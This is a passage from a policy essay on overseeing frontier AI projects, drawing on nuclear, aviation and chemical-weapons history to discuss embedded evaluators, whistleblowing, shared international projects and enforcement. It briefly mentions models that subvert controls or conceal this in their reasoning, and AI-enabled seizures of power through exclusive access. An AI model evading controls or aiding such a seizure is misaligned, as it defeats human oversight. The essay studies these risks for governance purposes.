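| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, roughly like the company's own risk staff | METR's own reports. Anthropic can request narrow removals, and METR can say what kind they were and whether it agrees |
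| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed materials | Two reports. Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

American nuclear inspectors gained a lot from walking around plants unescorted and questioning anyone they liked. By that standard, METR's position at Anthropic is close to a resident inspector's, and the OpenAI agreements are more like guided visits. Apollo's agreement could still be valuable, because Apollo will test OpenAI's claims that training didn't encourage models to subvert controls, that models haven't tried to do so during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo's own 2025 paper raised very similar questions.

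The restriction on conversations is a serious weakness. If an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and there is no other evidence, OpenAI can decline to confirm the statement. Apollo can then say publicly that OpenAI declined and how this limits its findings, but it can't report the warning itself. Readers would know that something was missing but couldn't tell whether it mattered.

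### Sharing the model and dividing control

Evaluators can discover that a few people are misusing a model, but they may not be able to stop them. Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. A legislature, for example, could use the same model the president uses to look for security flaws or check a legal argument. The company could let outsiders use the model over a secure connection instead of giving them copies, which would be easy to steal, though each new user could also misuse it.

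Dividing authority inside the organisation reduces what any one person can do secretly. Stix and colleagues propose a team to supervise the internal use of AI day to day and a separate board to oversee bigger decisions. Forethought recommends security controls that even senior executives can't switch off, and recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers.

How much protection a second approval gives depends on whether the officials are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of officials would approve an abuse of power. If two independent officials must agree, the chance that both will is 0.25%. But if a chief executive picks both for their loyalty, the second signature adds almost no protection.

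Control over American nuclear weapons is only partly divided. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president alone has the authority to order the launch. An AI company could likewise require two engineers to approve every change to a model while letting one executive decide what the model is for.

### Will somebody talk?

People often assume that a large secret project can't last because somebody will talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this, to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would need too many people to keep quiet. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of exposing the secret in a year, Grimes's formula for the chance of exposure within *t* years is

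L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

He estimated *p* from American secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and bad forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had a 50% chance of exposure by the time it emerged. The lowest result was 4.09 exposures per million people a year, and the highest was about 60 times greater. Over five years, they give these chances of exposure:

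| People who know the secret | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

A correction that Grimes published five weeks later concerns groups whose size changes and doesn't affect these figures. The formula is still odd for large groups, because it caps the expected number of exposures at one a year, however many people know. Adding up everyone's individual risk gives 87% instead of 81%.

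The evidence for *p* is a much bigger problem. The lowest rate comes from the surveillance case, in which Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing the secret. If only 300 knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, and a group of 1,000 would have an 81% chance of exposure instead of 2%. Grimes overcounted on purpose, to be generous to the conspirators. But he also used only secrets that came out, as Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* Any that are still hidden would lower the rate, and nobody can count them. With so few and such different cases, the model can only illustrate how much group size matters.

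The Manhattan Project shows why it is hard to decide whom to count when estimating the chance of a leak. For 125,000 people over three years, the lowest rate gives a 70% chance of exposure, but the American public learned of the bomb only when the government announced it. Most of the workers couldn't have revealed the secret because they didn't know it. A closed AI team might have only 50 people who know enough, and Forethought warns that AI could replace even some of those. Five years is also a long time to wait if the danger is a model that improves quickly.

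A warning from inside doesn't always reach somebody who will act on it. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI laboratory before the scandal became public. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking Truman to consider the moral case before using the bomb. They sent it through official channels, Groves held it up, and Truman apparently never saw it before Hiroshima.

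Governments can make exposure more likely by reducing what people lose by speaking out. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. Whistleblower laws can reduce the loss by banning dismissal and overriding confidentiality agreements when an employee reports to a regulator. If such a law raised the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model tenfold, a group of 1,000 would have an 18% chance of exposure over five years instead of 2%.

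The person who receives the report should be outside the employee's chain of command, have security clearance, and be required to investigate. An employee could then report a dangerous model without giving its details to a newspaper. A recent case at OpenAI shows the need for clear rules. According to thezvi, the company fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outside evaluators. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

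### What secrecy protects

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it helps prevent theft. Stolen designs probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two on its first atomic bomb, and someone who copies a finished AI model avoids all the work of training it. AI companies also fear that embedded evaluators could take what they learn to a competitor. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses this by letting Anthropic remove details of a model's architecture from METR's reports.

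Some knowledge is dangerous to publish. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested less pure graphite, relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much relying on heavy water delayed them, but publication would have helped them. Similarly, a company shouldn't publish the details of a flaw in its monitoring system before fixing it.

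Secrecy can also slow a race, but not reliably. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

These are good reasons to protect designs, training methods and unfixed security flaws. Overseers mostly need to know other things, such as what a model can do, what its developer lets it do and what has already gone wrong. Stimson could explain the bomb's purpose to congressional leaders without showing them how to build one. A confidential warning to a few officials is also less likely to start a race than a public announcement, though it wouldn't satisfy Kokotajlo's demand for public consent. If the government itself runs the project, that warning needs to reach legislators or judges whom the project's leaders can't dismiss.

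## Would one shared project be safer than many separate ones?

In March 1946, five American consultants proposed handing the Manhattan Project's most dangerous plants, and any others like them, to an international authority that would run them for every country. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) argued that rival countries couldn't safely run their own plants of this kind, however closely inspectors watched them. It is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

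Some researchers now propose something similar for AI. If all the rivals work on one project, none of them needs a secret project to keep up. But the shared project might itself become the biggest silo.

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

After about seven weeks of study, including visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, the consultants unanimously rejected a system in which countries would keep their own reactors and enrichment plants, promise not to build bombs, and let inspectors check. They had started out trying to make inspection work, but decided that this system would fail.

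Part of the difficulty was technical, because peaceful and military work are nearly identical for much of the way from mine to bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what a plant's owner intended to do with its product. They would need to watch every stage and know as much as the operators. An agency that did no research of its own would soon fall behind, and its inspectors couldn't search for a type of factory they had never heard of.

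The consultants thought the human problems were worse. They cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They thought few good scientists would want such a dreary job, and feared it would attract the sort of men who had enforced America's ban on alcohol. Constant checking would also imply that governments were acting in bad faith, and a government that suspected its neighbours would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

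The consultants were too pessimistic about inspecting declared plants. The IAEA now routinely inspects enrichment and plutonium plants that belong to individual countries. But most of those countries have given up nuclear weapons, whereas the consultants were thinking about the United States and the Soviet Union. The nuclear-armed powers still admit inspectors only to selected facilities.

### An authority that owned the dangerous work

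The proposed Atomic Development Authority would belong to the United Nations. It alone would mine uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium and study atomic explosives. Under licence, countries and companies could do safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine and running small research reactors. Later, they could also run power stations on fuel leased from the authority.

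Cheating would be much easier to recognise if the authority owned the mines. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to learn where the ore goes. Under the consultants' plan, any mine that the authority didn't run would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. This depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction and having few other commercial uses at the time.

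Running the plants would also keep the authority's staff expert, and the consultants thought talented people would join an organisation that was building something new. The engineers who designed the authority's reactors would visit the licensed ones, mainly to give advice, and would notice anything odd. The consultants expected this to work far better than formal inspection. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to allow access.

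The authority couldn't defend a plant against the host country's army, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. A government that seized the ones on its territory would reveal its intentions at once, and other countries could respond using similar plants on their own soil.

They also wanted to "denature" the leased fuel by mixing in material that made it unfit for bombs until somebody removed it. They estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one licensed power station might need two or three years to make a few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to control nuclear weapons, say that denaturing isn't technically possible. That is too sweeping for uranium, which can't be used in bombs once it is diluted enough, unless somebody enriches it again. But nobody has found an equally dependable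 method for plutonium, so the licensed power stations would have been more dangerous than the consultants believed.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch began on 14 June 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan.

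| | Consultants, March | Baruch, June | Gromyko, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The authority owns and runs all of it | The authority runs the most dangerous part, while private firms mine and refine | Governments keep it but give up weapons |
| First step | The authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
| Punishment | Other countries respond to the warning | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

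The March plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode. Baruch wanted penalties that no Security Council member could veto, possibly including atomic attack. He also proposed returning mining and refining to private companies. This weakened the original plan's best feature, because a mine outside the authority's control would no longer be evidence of a violation.

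The order of steps in Baruch's plan was a serious problem for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose this information at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, plants and bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. Gromyko's plan was just as lopsided, since it would have disarmed the United States before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union.

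The argument over the formal veto was probably a distraction. Acheson and Wallace both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real penalty would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to stop it.

### Could a better offer have succeeded?

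Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. Stalin would have seen monitoring close enough to reassure Washington as a threat to his state's survival. One side would have borne more of the risk, whatever order the steps came in. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, because their shrinking army couldn't defend Europe without it. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

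Other explanations focus more on individuals. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan, and Truman had picked him largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. One view, which Zaidi and Dafoe trace to the historian Shane Maddock, is that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* called the plan an early and serious attempt at control.

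Zaidi and Dafoe's reading is more convincing. Baruch made the offer worse, but the March plan already had many of the same faults from Moscow's point of view. It too began with raw materials, and it let the United States go on making bombs for an unspecified time. The consultants also assured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed halfway. They could hardly have won support for the plan in Washington otherwise. This is a single episode, however, and Zaidi and Dafoe concede that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

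### What CERN shows

People who want a shared AI project often point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Its founding agreement rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked together through CERN, and in 1967 it signed an agreement with a Soviet laboratory at Serpukhov.

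CERN shows that governments can share the cost and control of a huge technical project for decades. But it is weak evidence on whether they would share dangerous work. Finding a new particle gives nobody a weapon and brings very little commercial advantage, so no member loses by letting a rival watch. Even so, CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

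Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company whose designs Khan stole, is a closer precedent. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, overseen by a committee that needed each government's consent for important decisions. The arrangement has lasted, which shows that countries can share sensitive technology, though these three were already close allies. But Khan's theft suggests that every partner in a shared project, along with its suppliers, is another place where the technology can be stolen.

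### Proposals for a shared AI project

The review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven types, one of which is joint research. The proposals for joint or centralised development differ greatly in how much they would take away from existing projects.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the most ambitious version in 2023. Their consortium of countries would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced general-purpose AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. Like the Atomic Development Authority, which it closely resembles, the consortium is attractive because any rival project would be a violation in itself. But Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately left aside how to make such a ban politically possible and how to enforce it, the two problems that led the 1946 plan to fail.

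The same year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, described an "AI Safety Project" modelled partly on CERN. It would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to study how to make AI safe. The paper also described a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would spread access to advanced AI, especially to countries that might otherwise go without. It compares the Collaborative partly to the 1946 authority, though the Collaborative wouldn't have a monopoly.

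In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of AGI, and how to make such a project less dangerous. She doesn't say whether the government should do this. A commission that advises Congress on China had already called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI.

| Proposal | Members | Control | Access | Outside projects |
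|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis: consortium | Countries that sign | Member countries together | Members share the benefits | Banned if advanced and general, allowed if narrow |
| Ho and colleagues: Safety Project | Leading researchers and engineers | An international research body | Safety research for wide use | Companies carry on |
| Ho and colleagues: Collaborative | Governments and companies | A public-private partnership | Countries with little AI of their own | Companies carry on |
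| Hastings-Woodhouse: American project | The United States | The government, with a board that can refuse key steps | Warnings go to the board, chosen officials and internal auditors | Perhaps shut out for lack of computing power |

The last entry relies on the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might use it to reserve so much computing power for the project that private companies could no longer train frontier models. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without the involvement of Congress or the courts.

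The joint safety laboratory would be by far the easiest to set up because nobody would have to stop their own work, but for the same reason it wouldn't keep the companies from racing. Ho and colleagues also warn that companies may not let the laboratory use their best models, and that it may hire safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

An American project would end the race between American companies, but China would see it as a national effort to win the race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the government would probably start one to reach AGI first. She wants its leaders to remain free to abandon that goal if the evidence shows they can't reach it safely.

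More recent calls have mostly been for oversight. The 22 leaders who appealed to the UN in September 2026 asked for standards and verification, which would leave development in separate projects. But Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024, while admitting that it would require countries to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

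### Does merging reduce the danger?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five separate projects each have a 4% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (0.96)^5 = 18%

If a single shared project also had a 4% chance, merging would remove more than three-quarters of the overall risk. Merging would increase the overall risk only if the shared project were over four and a half times as risky as each separate one.

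A single project might well be safer than many separate ones. Nobody would skip a test for fear that a competitor would launch first. The best safety researchers would work together, and warnings wouldn't have to pass from one company to another, as one failed to do before the Three Mile Island accident. Stopping would also be easier, because the project wouldn't have to worry about rivals carrying on without it.

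The calculation leaves out several things that count against merging. Separate projects make some of the same mistakes because they copy one another's methods, so their combined risk may be lower than 18%. They also catch each other's mistakes, whereas a false belief about safety might survive for years in a single organisation where everyone had trained under the same people. If the members pooled all their computing power, the shared project might also reach dangerous capabilities sooner than any of them would alone.

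A single project could also increase the risk of somebody seizing control. If people who would misuse AI took over one of five companies, the other four would still have models of similar strength, but a monopoly would have no such rivals. Exclusive access is the most plausible danger in Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups, and a worldwide monopoly would make access as exclusive as possible.

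Merging therefore makes sense mainly if the members can see what the project is doing and stop it. By that test, a purely American project is the weakest of these proposals. It would concentrate as much power as an American monopoly could, but other countries would be unable to see what it was doing and would have no reason to give up their own work.

### Keeping a shared project in check

The first safeguard is to give several governments the power to block decisions. Suppose that five governments share control, and that each would notice and stop an abuse half the time. At least one would then stop it 97% of the time. But if each also blocked one sound decision in ten by mistake, 41% of sound decisions would fail. (Both figures assume that the governments judge independently, and close allies usually don't.)

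The members could require everyone's consent to train a more capable model but let any one of them order a temporary halt, because delaying a training run wastes money while delaying a shutdown could be catastrophic. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and would let technical staff as well as managers trigger an emergency pause. Her board would have to approve new models and any expansion of what existing ones may do. A member with a secret project of its own would gain by pausing the shared one, so this safeguard works only if somebody can find secret projects.

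The 1946 idea of spreading nuclear plants among countries could also apply to data centres. If one government took over the machines on its territory, the others would still have theirs. But they would have much less reliable warning of a breach, because a host government could quietly copy a model's weights and stay in the project, whereas sending troops to seize a plutonium plant would be hard to miss.

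Outside auditors are the second safeguard. Hastings-Woodhouse would set up an internal audit team and a second team, separate from the people managing the risks, to estimate the chance of catastrophe. She also wants a channel for dissent in which a representative argues a worried employee's case, so that the employee can stay anonymous, and someone has to resolve the concern. These are good ideas, but the auditors would still work for the project they were judging. An international project could have them answer to member governments instead.

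A monopoly makes good auditors hard to find, because nobody outside it would have recent experience of building the most advanced systems. The 1946 consultants anticipated this problem and warned against excluding outside experts from the dangerous work. A shared AI project could also have two teams assess each model without first seeing each other's conclusions. CERN has a similar arrangement, in which two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, use separate detectors on the same accelerator. In 2012 each found the Higgs boson in its own data. Having a second team would be worth bringing back some of the duplication that merging was supposed to remove.

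The last safeguard is wide access to results. The consultants expected that no secrets about atomic energy would remain once their authority was fully running, and they thought this was the firmest basis for security. CERN publishes its findings for anyone to use. An AI project couldn't safely publish its weights, but it could give all its members safety findings, accident reports and secure access to the model. Each government would then want proof that it was using the same model as the others, and that the staff in the host country didn't have a better one.

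## How does an oversight body stay independent and get its findings acted on?

Whoever supplied that proof would have to be independent of the people running the project, or the other governments would have no reason to believe it. If the proof showed cheating, somebody would also have to act on it. American regulators of nuclear power and aviation have struggled to stay independent of the companies they oversee. International inspectors in Iran and Syria were more independent, but governments took years to respond to their findings.

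### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's plants in 1947. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the commission both to help the industry grow and to keep it safe. Safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, so officials who were strict about safety made it harder for their colleagues to help the industry grow.

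The conflict became public in a dispute over emergency cooling. By the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors so large that a melting core might break through its containment building. Safety depended on backup water reaching the core after a pipe burst, but in small-scale tests much of the water escaped through the break. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers said they doubted the backup systems would work as the rules assumed. The regulators couldn't easily settle the question themselves, because the division that developed reactors controlled most of the safety research.

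In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and split its work between two agencies. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over reactor development and weapons. The staff who licensed and inspected reactors no longer worked for anyone whose job was to get reactors built.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the regulatory staff and rules of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and in 1979 the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. The AEC's split also left out the nuclear weapons plants, which the Department of Energy continued to both run and police. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to look for evidence of environmental crimes.

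The NRC still had to decide how much expense to impose on companies. In late 2001, its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of December and check for cracks. The NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through some 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than 1 cm thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

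The split also did not protect the NRC from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said Trump had acted without cause.

### Boeing's employees as regulators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. These employees stay on the manufacturer's payroll. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people in this system, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion a year.

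The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to lift the nose in some conditions. Boeing added software, called MCAS, to push it down. The first version activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The new version could act on the reading of a single sensor.

Some FAA engineers heard about the change, but the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not. A senior Boeing pilot discovered it in November 2016 and didn't tell the group, which left MCAS out of its report. The pilots' manuals didn't explain it either. Boeing badly wanted to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated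 wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. A House committee later found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test but didn't report it to the agency.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months later, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA lacked information before the first crash, but afterward it had its own estimate of the danger and still didn't ground the aircraft.

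The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it and give them an FAA adviser they can talk to directly. Managers who improperly pressure these individuals face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to those systems. The FAA must review new or unusual critical features before delegating their certification.

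These are sensible remedies for what went wrong, but the employees still depend on Boeing for their careers. An expert group set up under the act reported in February 2024 that retaliation was still possible, partly because Boeing managers could influence their pay. In January 2024, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The act mainly concerns design approval, so it was unlikely to prevent a manufacturing fault like this.

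### Iran, from exposure to the Security Council

In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed secret nuclear work in the country. IAEA inspectors investigated and soon reported breaches of Iran's safeguards agreement. But the agency's board didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and reported it to the UN Security Council only in February 2006. Britain, France and Germany had been negotiating with Iran in the meantime and wanted to keep referral as a threat. The Security Council told Iran to halt some of its work and, when Iran didn't, imposed the first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure.

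Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement, in which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much closer inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018, objecting, among other things, that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors found that Iran kept complying at first, then complied less as American sanctions intensified. The inspections had worked, but Iran was punished even though it had passed them, which gave it less reason to keep complying.

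On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because it hadn't explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June.

Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities of 25 kg. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but can't check. The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended the inspections used to track the uranium.

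The IAEA has never inspected Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June, a day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing stopped the visit, and seventeen months later the agency still couldn't confirm exactly where the plant was.

Inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites by November 2025, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. War broke out again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, nearly 15 months after its finding. Russia and China voted against, and either could veto any Security Council action, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security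 Council* (2026) points out.

In November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It suggested that Iran let inspectors back gradually. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections depended on an end to attacks and threats, while the United States and its European allies insisted that no country can suspend a safeguards agreement on its own (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

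The Western governments have the better legal argument, but Iran's fear is understandable because a report on where its remaining uranium is stored would also show Israel and the United States where to bomb. This is a severe case of the transparency-security trade-off, and inspectors cannot resolve it unless those two governments offer some assurance against attack.

### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under the threat of American strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. Its declared chemicals left the country in 2014 to be destroyed.

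OPCW inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. They raised 26 issues with Syria over the years, but only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on one village in March 2017. The OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the sites used to prepare the attacks, but Syria declared neither.

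In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before, but a government that had used nerve gas on its own people was unlikely to care much about it. Russia protected Syria from harsher measures in the Security Council.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. They think more than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in his chemical weapons program, and had visited over 20 by May 2026. That month they reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. In August they verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). Some evidence may be lost for good, because 75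 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

The inspectors had said for more than a decade that the declaration was incomplete, and they were right, but they got to the weapons only after the government changed. If they had closed the file in 2014 to avoid a dispute, the new government and those helping it would have known much less about what to look for.

Syria was supposed to regain its rights in the OPCW only once it had met all the demands made of it in 2020. *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025) instead allowed the council to restore them on the basis of "any progress made". The council did so in July 2026, six weeks after the OPCW reported that Syria still hadn't completed any of the demands. The exception seems reasonable for a government that was cooperating and hadn't built the weapons. The members said it set no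 precedent, but the next suspended government will surely cite it as one.

### Why nobody requests a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more forceful procedure, which no member has ever used, even against Syria under Assad. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can't refuse them. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

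After the inspectors arrive, the accused state can spend up to 108 hours negotiating access to the site, and in that time it could easily remove a small stock of shells. It can also cover equipment that it says has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is 70% sure another is hiding weapons at a site, and that inspectors would find them 40% of the time if they were there. The inspection then has only a 28% chance of proving the accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still think there is a 58% chance that the weapons were there, but everyone else will think the accused country has been cleared. The accuser may also have had to reveal its intelligence sources, and it can expect a retaliatory inspection of its own laboratories.

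Governments therefore choose something less risky. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited OPCW experts to identify the poison on British soil and did not demand an inspection in Russia. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, though the OPCW had not officially investigated. Each year that nobody uses the procedure makes a first request look more hostile. The right may still deter some cheats, since a state can't be sure that its rivals will never use it, but there is no way to measure this.

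New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, avoided much of this awkwardness because neither country had to accuse the other of anything before inspecting it. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and let each make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design.

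### When one party leaves

The two countries carried out 328 of these inspections before stopping in March 2020 because of Covid. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. The treaty had a commission for settling disputes, but it decided by consensus, and Russia stopped coming to its meetings. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and that June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

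Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Each side could still count the other's missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile, so neither could properly check whether the other was complying. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor ready.

Under New START, the United States had no outside body to appeal to, and such a body probably couldn't have made Russia readmit American inspectors. Iran's case is similar in practice, even though the IAEA has a legal right to be there. Wasil concludes that compliance with international agreements changes with politics. He therefore thinks an AI agreement should aim to gain time for safety research rather than to hold back dangerous systems permanently.

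### Votes and money

Inspectors report facts, but member states usually vote on what to do about them. How many states it takes to block a decision makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each member is 90% likely to support action, independently of the others:

| Rule | Example | Who can block action | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | New START's commission, the Wassenaar Arrangement | Any member | 2.5% with 35 members |
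| Majority | The IAEA's board | Half of those voting | Almost 100% with 35 members |
| Great-power veto | The UN Security Council | Any of five permanent members | 59% |

Real governments don't decide independently, and members of a consensus body often drop their objections in exchange for something else. But the table shows why a consensus body is poorly suited to judging one of its own members.

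Majority voting has let oversight bodies issue findings despite great-power objections. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. The following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have their own inspectors identify the attackers. The accused can more easily dismiss a majority verdict as politics, as Iran's mission did in September when it complained that the IAEA board had acted "nonconsensually", but the vote still put the finding on record. In October the Security Council voted 11 to 2 to put Iran on its agenda. Russia and China objected but couldn't block the move, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*).

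Penalties can also come into force automatically unless members agree to stop them. Under the 2015 Iran deal, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia couldn't use its veto to stop this, because keeping the sanctions lifted required a new resolution, which Britain or France could veto. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The mechanism prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it couldn't make every country enforce them.

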